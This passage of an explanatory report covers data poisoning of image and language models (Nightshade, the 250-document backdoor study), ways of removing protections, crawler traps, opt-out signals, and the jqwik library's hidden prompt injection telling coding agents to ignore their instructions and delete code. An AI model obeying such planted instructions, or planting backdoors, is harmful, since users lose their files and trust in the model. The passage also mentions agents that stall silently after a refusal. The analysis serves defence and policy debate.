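Here x is the original artwork and Ω(x, T) is the same artwork repainted in the target style T. Φ converts a picture into its features, the numbers an image generator uses to represent it. LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to people, p is the maximum visible change allowed, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The original and the repainted version show the same subject, so their features differ mostly in style. Glaze can therefore use the small visible change it is allowed mainly to alter style.

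In the original surveys, more than 1,100 people, mostly professional artists, compared an artist's real work with imitations from a fine-tuned model and judged whether Glaze had protected the style. For imitations made with Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, participants rated the protection successful over 93% of the time, compared with under 5% when the artist hadn't used Glaze. The figure was still 87% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the available work.

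Glaze does not protect artists against a model that only processes the picture as input. In the same experiments, a captioning model described cloaked artworks correctly. ImageProtector, from the profiling experiments, is instead meant to stop a model from answering questions about a picture.

### How Nightshade teaches a wrong association

Glaze works best when most of the training pictures are cloaked. That is realistic when someone trains a model to copy one artist, but not when a company trains on billions of pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that corrupting a general image generator with Glaze's method took about 800 pictures per subject. They designed Nightshade to do it with about 100.

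Nightshade relies on even a huge dataset containing relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a popular set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures. Someone who wants to corrupt what a model learns about dogs only has to outweigh the pictures related to dogs.

To make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs, Nightshade starts with real dog photos whose captions focus on dogs. It uses an open image generator to make many typical cat pictures and pairs each dog photo with one of them. It then changes the dog photo's pixels, within a limit on visible change, until the photo's features resemble those of the cat picture. People still see a dog with a matching caption, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Because the generated cats are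 similar, the poisoned pictures all shift the model in the same direction, while the effects of ordinary dog photos vary and partly cancel out.

In most of the tests, the researchers updated an existing image generator with 100,000 new pictures. Adding 50 poisoned pictures made it draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 raised this to at least 84%. The damage also spread to related words. With 200 poisoned pictures, one version of Stable Diffusion failed on 96% of requests for the poisoned subject and 94% for the most closely related subjects, but only 5% for distant ones.

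Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each damaged the whole model, leaving it worse than an image generator from 2017. That took 25,000 poisoned pictures, one for every four clean ones in a standard update, so an attack of this size would take a large campaign.

Poisoning a model trained from scratch may also take more than the headline figure of 100 poisoned pictures. In that test, the poisoned pictures had to equal about 2% of the clean pictures related to the subject. About 0.1% of the 600 million pictures, or 624,000, relate to "dragon". If the same ratio held at that scale, poisoning "dragon" would take about 12,500 pictures, which a large community of fantasy artists could supply but a single illustrator couldn't.

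Shan and colleagues presented Nightshade as a way to discourage companies from ignoring opt-out signals, since a company that paid for licensed pictures would avoid the poison. People downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. By 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had over 8.8 million downloads, according to the project page for LightShed, a program that removes the changes they make to pictures. Download counts don't measure how many treated pictures are online or how many have ended up in anyone's training data.

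### Removing the changes

The Nightshade experiments tested several defences a company might try, such as discarding pictures that are unusually hard for a model to learn from, or replacing every caption. These lowered the poison's success rate by less than 6%. None of the defences had been trained to recognise Nightshade's changes.

Anyone can download the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran them on their own pictures and trained a neural network to recognise what the tools had added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network ignores the subject of a picture and reconstructs only the added pattern. If the pattern is complex enough to count as a protection, LightShed subtracts it from the picture.

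LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no untreated ones. Foerster and colleagues report that a single network could recognise several protections, including Glaze. They share the code only with researchers who request it, but others could reproduce the method.

Shan and colleagues had argued that detection would still help artists, because a company that recognised Nightshade in a picture would leave it out of its training data. That would give many artists what they wanted, but a company that can remove the changes can train on the cleaned picture instead, so the artist again depends on the company's choice. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, quotes her as saying that artists who use such tools are "still at risk".

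Glaze had already been attacked and updated once. *GLEAN* (2024) describes how other researchers removed Glaze's changes by adding random noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an image generator. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant, and *GLEAN* then reported promising results in cleaning pictures protected by that version. The update couldn't protect copies that other people had already saved.

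By 2026, removing a protection no longer took a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary image-editing models to remove the noise. They tested this on six protections, including Mist, which has the same purpose as Glaze, but not on Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, they fine-tuned an image generator on 19 Van Gogh pictures protected with Mist. A classifier listed Van Gogh among its three best guesses for only 1.3% of the resulting images. When they fine-tuned on the same pictures after cleaning them with FLUX, an open editing model, the figure was 74.6%.

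In the same experiments, LightShed failed to remove Mist's changes properly. In over 85% of comparisons, participants preferred images from a model trained on unprotected pictures to images from one trained on pictures that LightShed had cleaned. There were only 15 participants, but the result suggests that LightShed may not work equally well on every protection.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build a stronger protection against deepfakes by testing each change to a picture against an editing model while creating it. Only 17% of the 17 test pictures kept their protection. Some protections may fail even without a deliberate attack. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that routine processing can weaken a change when the software handling the picture uses a different model from the one the protection was designed for.

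Glaze may still hinder someone who trains on an artist's pictures unchanged, but it is much weaker against anyone who cleans them first. An AI company can add a cleaning step for all its pictures at once.

### The 250-document study

Writers can't hide changes in text the way artists can hide them in pixels, but a model can still learn a fault from poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many poisoned documents this takes, using tests by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

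They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up keyword and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only in response to a keyword. In this case, the keyword would make a poisoned model write gibberish.

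The backdoor worked in models of all four sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably in any of them with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

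The number may stay nearly constant because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. However, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggests the rule may not be general. In its experiments with gibberish and unwanted changes of language, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and how far it had been trained.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would damage a current chatbot. Its largest model is small by the standards of December 2026, and none of the models it trained from scratch had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic notes in its own account that faults such as bypassing safety rules have been harder to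 plant than gibberish.

The poisoned models wrote normally unless they saw the keyword, so the result also doesn't show that 250 bad pages can make a model worse in general. Making ChatGPT less useful for everyone would require a much broader effect, and the study didn't test how many documents that would take.

### A homemade trigger

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a certain keyword could give site owners something close to a planted refusal trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that content providers could put the keyword on their pages, which would trigger the backdoor whenever a RAG system retrieved one. Anthropic mentions the same possibility.

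A keyword planted by poisoning training data would resemble Anthropic's test refusal string, but it would trigger nonsense instead of a refusal. People could create one without a company's help, and it could affect every model trained on the poisoned data. Anyone who learned the keyword could also use it against other people, for example by pasting it into a shared document that an assistant had to read.

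The poison would first have to get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), estimates how likely this is for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated it on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset.

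| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Remaining page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Remaining page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. An automated program could do that, since it would skip the many pages without comments.

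Site owners can put whatever they like on their own pages, so they don't need a comment section. If their pages passed the remaining steps as often as the ones in the simulation, about 4% would reach the dataset. An owner would then need about 6,300 pages, all of them already in Common Crawl, to get 250 into the dataset. Few people have a personal website that big, so most owners would have to agree on a keyword with others and poison their sites together.

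Gibberish also works poorly as poison if a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training, as some now do. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish, while about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Later training weakened the effect of those claims. Among models that had learned to favour one company over another, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect after training on clean conversations, while one about ten times larger kept under 15%.

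All these experiments measured what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can also make an AI agent take a harmful action after full training, a question earlier studies had left open.

### Crawler traps

A crawler trap can work by wasting a crawler's time, even if none of its pages get into a dataset. Fast Company Middle East's *What are AI tarpits?* names three that website owners can install: Nepenthes, Iocaine and Quixotic. When a crawler follows a link into the trap, it receives a page of automatically generated nonsense. The links on that page lead only to more such pages, and the software generates a new one each time the crawler follows a link.

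Nepenthes, which appeared in January 2025, also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Its developer warned that a site using it could disappear from search results, because it can trap search engines' crawlers too. The site's owner also pays for the computing power that produces the pages.

Cloudflare introduced a milder version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects a misbehaving crawler, it adds hidden links to the site that lead to AI-written pages about real but unrelated scientific facts. Cloudflare chose accurate material to avoid spreading misinformation. The links also help identify bots, because a human visitor is unlikely to follow several of them in a row.

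A trap's owner can see from the server logs that a crawler has wasted some time requesting thousands of worthless pages, but not whether anyone trained a model on the text. The crawler's operator can limit the damage by capping the number of pages it requests per site. The filters in the Graf experiment removed most ordinary pages, and nonsense would be even less likely to pass. Fast Company Middle East explains how bad text could make a chatbot's answers worse but gives no example of a trap doing so.

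Traps also do little against user-triggered fetches. An assistant that opens one article at a user's request has no need to follow links into the maze, so it can read the article as usual.

### The "poison AI" movement

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began encouraging people to feed AI crawlers text that would damage the models trained on it. Futurism reported that the project's members worked for major US AI companies, but the claim came from a single source who had spoken to The Register, a technology news site. Website owners could take part by passing the poisoned text on to crawlers.

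TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that includes artists using Nightshade and people who want to flood the web with misleading AI-written text. Some hope that worse models will discourage companies from taking creative work without permission. The article reports no measured effect on ChatGPT or Gemini and notes that large companies filter and review their data.

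It expresses more concern about specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which may learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. If that is right, the movement could do the most harm to organisations that never scraped its members' work, and might have little effect on large companies with good filters.

One much-discussed case did change what deployed chatbots told people. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who published a fake article ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the ranking as fact, but Claude did not.

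Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching the web, since a day is too short for it to have gone through training and reached the public in a new model. The case is therefore good evidence that one page can influence an assistant's live answers, but almost no evidence about whether poisoning works in training. The journalist had also picked a subject with no competing sources.

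### Text that makes a data filter discard a page

Most people who plant refusal triggers want AI systems to leave their work alone and don't particularly want to damage a model. The closest equivalent in training is text that makes a company's data filter discard the page. The crawler still downloads the page, but the model is never trained on it.

Some filters have been easy to set off. A writer who knew the rules for C4, a large dataset of web text for training language models, could have kept a page out of it by adding one curly bracket. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google, who described in 2020 how they built C4, discarded pages with curly brackets because these usually meant stray computer code. They also discarded pages that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms, or the placeholder Latin that designers use before the real text is ready.

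The word list also removed a lot of harmless writing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 audit of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, estimated that the list excluded 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% in White American English. This is a training-stage version of over-refusal, since a filter that looks only at words can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from one that a community uses about itself. For this reason, a planter can't count on every developer keeping such a filter.

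Filters for weapons material are more selective. For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training. They flagged documents using a list of technical terms, then used a classifier to judge most of these by their content. Models trained on the remaining text showed much less knowledge of biological threats, even after long further training on text about them. OpenAI says it also filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its open gpt-oss models.

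Forbidden-topic text on a web page might therefore keep the page out of some training sets as well as causing refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this on an otherwise ordinary page. A classifier that considers the whole document could accept a gardening blog despite one alarming paragraph, and a developer could delete the paragraph and train on the rest.

A canary string is a more honest request. It is a long random string that people who write tests for AI systems put in their files, with a note asking developers not to train on any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions published in 2022, includes one to keep its questions and answers out of training data. A website owner could add the same kind of string to a page without giving human readers reason for alarm.

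The evidence on whether developers honour canary strings is discouraging. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the model's training data. In 2024, a user of the forum LessWrong reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4 could both reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. The models may have learned it from pages discussing the test, not from the test files, but a developer that discarded every document containing the string would have removed those pages too.

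A canary string can at least provide evidence of a violation. If a model can complete a random string that appears only on one person's website, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on it, because models often fail to memorise text they have seen only a few times.

An owner who wants a page left out may also overestimate how much a planted string helps. In the Graf simulation, software extracted the text of pages with ordinary comments, and the filters then kept only about 7% of those pages. Even if every developer had honoured the string, it would have changed the outcome only for that 7%.

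### Comparison with planted refusal triggers

| Method | Stage affected | Systems affected | What the owner can see | Harm to others | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted refusal trigger | A model reads the page | Assistants and agents whose safeguards react | A refusal, if the owner tests each system | Users lose harmless answers, and an agent may stop unrelated work | Changed safeguards, a filter or another model |
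| Glaze | Fine-tuning on an artist's pictures | Image generators trained on cloaked copies | Nothing, unless the owner trains a model or finds imitations | Little, apart from faint changes to the picture | Cleaning the picture |
| Nightshade | Training of a general image generator | Generators trained on enough poisoned pictures | Almost nothing about the owner's own pictures | Everyone who asks for the subject gets worse pictures | Cleaning, more clean training or an older model |
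| Poisoned text with a keyword | Training, then reading | Language models trained on enough poison | Gibberish when someone uses the keyword | Strangers can use the keyword too | Filtering, rewriting or later training |
| Crawler trap | Collection of pages | Crawlers that follow its links | Requests in the server's records | Search crawlers may get stuck, and both sides waste computing power | A page limit or a crawler that recognises the trap |
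| Text for a data filter, or a canary string | Selection of training data | Models from developers that use that filter | Usually nothing, unless the dataset is public | Little from a canary string, more from offensive words | A changed filter, or a developer that ignores the string |

A planted refusal trigger is the easiest of these methods to test, since anyone can ask an assistant about the page and see whether it refuses. People who use Nightshade, or who write text meant to trigger a training-data filter, may wait months for a new model and still not know whether their work affected it. They can easily keep using a method long after it has stopped working.

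Refusal triggers and poisoning also harm different people. A refusal trigger mostly affects someone who asks an AI system to handle the page, although TomWikiAssist's saved history showed that it can also affect later tasks. Poisoning, if it works, affects people who have never visited the page, including those who use the model for unrelated work. A canary string harms neither group, but it works only if the developer agrees to look for it.

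If a developer leaves a page out of training, the finished model won't know its contents unless the same material appears elsewhere or the model looks it up. A refusal trigger, by contrast, has to work every time a model reads the page. But the exclusion may not carry over to the next model, because the developer will collect data again, perhaps with different filters, and may still have the page from an earlier crawl.

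## A software library that told AI agents to delete code

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a free library for testing programs written in Java. Whenever it ran, this version printed a line telling AI agents to ignore their instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. An agent that obeyed would have deleted its user's files, which neither refusal triggers nor data poisoning is meant to do.

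No confirmed case of that is known. A user found the line two days after the release, and Link soon replaced it with a milder one. By then, programmers were arguing about what a library's maintainer may do to people who use the library with AI.

### How the message reached agents

With jqwik, a programmer states a rule that should always hold, such as that sorting a list never changes its length. The library then tries up to 1,000 generated inputs to find one that breaks the rule, and prints the results as text. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test reads that text, changes the code and runs the tests again. Link's message appeared in the middle of the printed results, which made it a prompt injection from the library's maintainer.

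In *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt describes the seven lines of code that Link added. The lines printed the message, then twice sent a standard command that erases the current line of a terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands. Someone watching a terminal would have seen nothing. Software that records output instead of displaying it doesn't carry out the command, so the message remained in logs and in the text that agents received.

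Link's function was called printMessageForCodingAgents, and anyone who read the source could see what it did. Nesbitt points out that packages usually do the reverse and hide their behaviour from people who read the code. But few users would have read the source, because many projects get updates through Dependabot, a service that proposes new versions automatically, and a minor update to a testing library rarely gets much review.

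Security scanners were unlikely to help either. They look for things like network connections, changes to files and disguised code, whereas jqwik only printed a short English sentence. Nesbitt notes that jqwik would also pass a check that the release came from its real maintainer through the normal process, because Link published the message himself.

### Disclosure and the second version

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line on 27 May after a Dependabot update and traced it to the compiled library. Batllet then opened an issue (a public report) on jqwik's GitHub page and suggested documenting the message, adding a setting to control it, or replacing it with a harmless instruction, but did not ask Link to remove the message. The issue was closed the same day, after Link added an explanation to the user guide.

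Accounts differ on whether Link warned users beforehand. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the original release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour, and Batllet found no mention of it there either. Nesbitt, writing on 28 May, found a line in the notes that "strongly discouraged" using the new version with coding agents. Both could be right, since a warning against using agents doesn't reveal that the library will tell them to delete files. Link had also revised the notes by then. According to Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection*, he responded to the complaint by publishing the message in full.

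Version 1.10.1 followed shortly afterwards. The table compares it with the first version, using the description in jqwik's own user guide.

| | Version 1.10.0 | Version 1.10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the message tells agents to do | Delete jqwik tests and code | Stop using jqwik and ignore its test results |
| On a terminal | Erased immediately | Visible unless the user turns on a setting to hide it |
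| In logs and text passed to agents | Visible | Visible |

The new setting changes only what people see on a terminal. The guide describes no way for a user to keep the message from reaching an agent.

### What agents did with it

Batllet's encounter with the message is the best documented. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, pointed out the message on the first test run, deleted nothing and found the file it came from. It also saved a note so that later sessions on the same project would recognise the message. Batllet reported the encounter to Anthropic as a possible test case for other agents.

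OSNews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for "AI" agents*, the first news report, dismissed Batllet's long posts as AI-generated. Link had also asked whether he was dealing with a person or a chatbot. Even if Claude wrote the posts, other people could check their claims about the library, and Nesbitt and Snyk describe the same code. But the account of what Claude did in that session depends on Batllet's word.

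Another user opened an issue with a title claiming that embedded malware had destroyed months of work. Nobody appears to have confirmed it. Programmers who discussed the claim suspected it was fake and asked why the user couldn't restore the files from version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project. An agent could still have deleted files that the user had never saved there, or the saved history itself. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik's May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* treats the deletions as fact, but no known case supports that, and Snyk's answer to whether the message worked is "Mostly no."

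That fits the MutedRAG experiments, in which GPT-5.2 mostly ignored planted instructions to abandon the user's question. Link's message was unrelated to the user's request and called for a destructive action, and a careful model could treat either as a warning sign. But nobody seems to have tested the message across a range of agents. Snyk warns that a weaker agent might have obeyed it and left its user without a clear record of what had happened to the files.

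The message had more effect on people than on agents. Batllet's coding agent ignored it, but Batllet objected to it and removed jqwik from the project. That achieved Link's aim of stopping agents from using jqwik, at least in that project. A maintainer of the software that connects Java programs to the PostgreSQL database also said he would look for another library.

### Openly declared resistance

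Link considers generative AI unethical and believes a software project has the right to oppose it. In a long essay, he blamed the technology for using huge amounts of energy, spreading misinformation and mishandling other people's intellectual property. He called the jqwik message "openly communicated resistance" and ended the argument on GitHub by comparing the message to swearing at someone. On that view, the message was rude to a program, but nobody had to follow it.

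He presented the erase command as a courtesy to human readers, and in a later blog post he also said he didn't want to see the line himself. That may well have been his reason, but it doesn't fit well with the claim of openness. The command removed the message from the screen where a person was most likely to notice it, and Link published the full text only after Batllet complained. The claim is more convincing for version 1.10.1, which shows the message by default and had a full explanation in its guide.

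OSNews was more sympathetic to Link. It accused AI's supporters of mass scraping and taking creative work without permission, and said their opponents had mostly stuck to bans, bot blockers and crawler traps. It still called the jqwik message an escalation.

Batllet accepted that developers may exclude AI agents from their software but objected to this method. Batllet argued that an agent has no interests of its own, so the trap instead harms "the human operator downstream" whose work the agent deletes. Gizmodo's *Dev says he's getting threats after leaving a booby trap* quotes another participant, who called the trap "petulance beyond measure."

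The objection about who would be harmed is hard to answer. The companies whose conduct Link criticises would have lost nothing if an agent had deleted a customer's tests. If stronger agents generally ignore such messages, as Claude Code did, the messages would mainly harm people using weaker agents, including some who use them because they are cheap.

### Malware, or only text

Nesbitt compares jqwik with earlier protestware, which is software that its maintainer has changed as a protest. In January 2022, the maintainer of two JavaScript packages, colors and faker, replaced their code with endless loops. Two months later, node-ipc began overwriting files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Other packages only displayed anti-war messages. Nesbitt considers jqwik closest to this last group because it also only produced text, but as far as he can tell, it was the first to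 address the text to a program.

Those who called jqwik malware thought this made little difference. They argued that Link wanted to cause deletions and used the trust that people place in a library they have already installed. Some users might not have known they had it, because one package can install another, so it was unrealistic to expect them to read the website first.

Others blamed the people running the agents. One programmer argued that if an employee read the same sentence in a test log and deleted the project, the company would retrain or dismiss the employee, and nobody would call the log malware. The programmer concluded that a company that replaces the employee with an agent has a duty to check that the agent is an acceptable substitute.

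The comparison is sound as advice to companies but weaker as a defence of Link. Hardly any employee would obey such a line, and he addressed it to programs because some of them might. Someone who tries to exploit a user's careless trust in an agent can still be at fault.

Limiting what agents may do also doesn't fully protect users. Snyk recommends blocking file changes while tests run. But an agent reads the results after the run, when it needs permission to edit the code and often the tests, which are the files Link's message told it to delete. Regular backups stored where the agent can't reach them would limit the loss even if the agent obeyed.

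### Who might be liable

One participant in the GitHub discussion suggested that the message could be illegal in some countries. Link told Ars Technica that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer. No lawyer appears to have published an analysis of the case, and there is no known lawsuit or prosecution.

Programmers argued anyway about whether Link had broken the law, mostly the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some thought the Act couldn't apply because Link had never accessed anyone's computer. But one of its offences requires no access. It covers someone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. A court would still have to decide whether Link caused the damage if another company's software read his sentence and acted on it. Since nobody has shown that any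 damage occurred, a case would probably have to allege an attempt.

The Act defines damage to include making data or a system unavailable, so someone who posted a refusal trigger to shut down a particular agent could, in principle, face the same question. No court seems to have considered either situation.

The software licence gives Link little support. jqwik uses the Eclipse Public License, an open-source licence that doesn't forbid use with AI, and Link put his anti-AI clause in the user guide. Someone who ran jqwik with an agent ignored his wishes but didn't break the licence by doing so. The licence also disclaims liability as far as the law allows, but it's unclear whether that would cover deliberate harm.

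Snyk lists other unanswered questions. One is whether AI companies would be liable if their agents carried out such instructions for paying customers. Another is what Maven Central, the public registry that distributed jqwik, should do when a legitimate release contains text meant to mislead an agent.

### Withholding and damaging

A refusal trigger withholds something that belongs to the person who planted it. If an assistant won't summarise a blog, the user doesn't get the summary but loses nothing they already had. Link's first message instead targeted tests that other people had written, which belonged to them even though they needed his library to run.

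He could have withdrawn the library instead. The author of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript package, did that in 2016. Many projects that depended on it couldn't be installed, but nobody's own files were deleted.

Withholding can also set someone back more than damage does. Suppose one person leaves an agent working overnight to compare documents from 20 suppliers. The third document contains a refusal trigger, the session ends without an error message, and in the morning the person finds nothing done and has lost a night's work. Another person's agent obeys the jqwik message and deletes 40 tests, which its user restores from version control in five minutes.

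Since the size of the loss can't separate the two cases, a better test is what would happen if the agent's software worked well. An agent that reported the refusal and went on to the fourth document would have compared the other 19 by morning. The supplier withheld one document, and the rest of the loss came from software that stopped without alerting anyone. With the jqwik message, the harm occurs when the agent follows the planted instruction exactly.

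The distinction is less clear when the person planting a trigger knows that the refusal will spread beyond one session. The Wikipedia editor who stopped TomWikiAssist may not have expected the agent's unrelated sessions to fail too. Someone who posted the same string to cause such an outage would be disabling another person's system, even though no files were lost. An agent could also stop halfway through changing a program and leave it broken, though the owner of a web page could rarely foresee that.

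Version 1.10.1 tells agents not to use jqwik, which withholds the library, but it also tells them to ignore jqwik's test results, which could harm the user's own program. Suppose a test shows that an online shop charges some customers twice. An agent that refused to use jqwik could tell its user that it hadn't run the test, but one that ran the test and ignored the result might report that the shop was ready to open.

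## Opt-outs that AI companies recognise

People who want AI systems to leave their work alone can ask openly instead of planting a trigger. Website owners can put a request in robots.txt, which the largest AI companies have promised to follow when they collect training data. Since October 2026, four companies have backed a single request that covers all four. These requests have much less effect on assistants that open a page for a user. They also don't help people whose names appear on websites they don't run.

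### A separate request for each crawler

A robots.txt file lists a site's rules for crawlers, but nothing enforces them. Under the published standard, a crawler follows the group of rules that names it, and uses the general group, marked with an asterisk, only if no group names it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startups' websites, uses the same rule to determine which crawlers each site allows.

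This rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose a site's general group closes the folder /diary/ to all crawlers, and the owner later adds a group that closes only /photos/ to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler. ClaudeBot now has its own group and can ignore the general one, so the owner has accidentally opened /diary/ to it.

According to Anthropic, its three crawlers all follow robots.txt, and owners can block each one separately.

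| Crawler | If the owner blocks it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic leaves the site's future material out of its training data | Material that Anthropic collected earlier may stay |
| Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic doesn't index the site for search | Claude may find the site through another company's search engine |
| Claude-User | Claude can't fetch the site when a user asks about it | The user can paste the text into the chat |

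An essayist who opposes training but is happy for readers to ask Claude about an essay would block only ClaudeBot. Someone who wants to keep Claude out completely has to block all three crawlers and repeat the rules on every subdomain. There are separate instructions for the browsers that Anthropic runs so that Claude can complete tasks for users.

Claude also gets search results from other companies. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* suggests keeping a page out of those results with a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines not to list it. People using those search engines won't find the page either. Other owners disappear from Claude's results by accident. Fox (2026) warns in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking Google's search crawler also blocks Brave, the search engine Claude uses.

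Blocking a crawler's network addresses can undo an opt-out in robots.txt. If a firewall answers "forbidden" when a crawler asks for the file, the standard allows the crawler to treat the site as having no restrictions. Anthropic also warns that blocking its crawlers' addresses may not be a lasting opt-out, because the crawlers then can't read robots.txt.

Owners also have to keep up with crawlers' names. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) found that hundreds of sites, including Reuters, had blocked two Anthropic crawlers that were no longer in use but not ClaudeBot. Many had copied an old list. Anthropic then configured ClaudeBot to follow rules written for the two older crawlers, so those blocks took effect, but the owners had to rely on the company's goodwill.

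Despite these problems, many sites use robots.txt against AI. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, the public web archive, and about 38% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment system, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost none to cover more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites in the training datasets that researchers examined.

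### Pages that an assistant opens for its user

Most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt, according to Fox. Anthropic's Claude-User is an exception. OpenAI used to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, which opens pages at users' request, but removed that commitment from its documentation, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports.

A company can argue that such a fetch is like a person opening the page in a browser, which robots.txt was never meant to prevent. This argument is reasonable when someone asks for help with one article, but less convincing when an agent opens 300 pages to compile a report and its user visits none of them, because the site then handles the load of a crawler and gains no reader.

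To keep these fetchers out, Fox recommends that the server check each visitor's declared name and return "forbidden" to unwanted ones. A server block keeps the text from reaching the model, so unlike a planted refusal trigger, it doesn't depend on the model's safeguards. But it works only on software that identifies itself accurately. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025, Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

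Google builds its AI Overviews from pages already in its search index, so blocking a user-triggered fetcher doesn't keep a site out of them. Google now lets site owners opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that opting out doesn't by itself change a site's ranking in ordinary results and has no effect on AI training. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* reports that a British code of conduct legally requires Google to let publishers remove their content from AI search features, and to get their consent before fine-tuning models on it.

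### How often crawlers comply

Published compliance figures vary widely, partly because they mix different kinds of visit. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. Some of those requests probably came from user-triggered fetchers whose operators had never promised to comply. The figure could rise because people use assistants more, even if training crawlers don't change their behaviour.

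Earlier academic findings were mixed too. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another that found moderate compliance among AI bots. Some violations in the second study were due to spoofing, in which a bot gives another bot's name, so a site owner who sees "GPTBot" in the server logs may want to check the visitor's network address before blaming OpenAI.

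*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a newer figure that looks much worse than it is. ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, measured requests to more than 50 publishers' properties over 30 days. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, of which just 0.15% were for robots.txt.

A crawler doesn't need to read robots.txt before every page, because the standard lets it keep a copy, normally for up to 24 hours. At 0.15%, a billion requests include 1.5 million for the file, or 50,000 a day, which is about 1,000 a day for each of the 50 properties. That is consistent with regular checking, although a property can have several subdomains, each with its own file, and the average could be this high even if one crawler never checks. The figure also doesn't show what the crawlers did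 after reading the file.

*AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 20 November 2026) describes how bots disregarded a request to stay out from Bay City News, a local news organisation in California, which then turned to blocking them. One newsroom's experience can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates why publishers who start with a request often end up blocking bots.

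### One request to several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would recognise a shared opt-out from AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the proposal and submitted it that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anthropic began supporting it at the same time.

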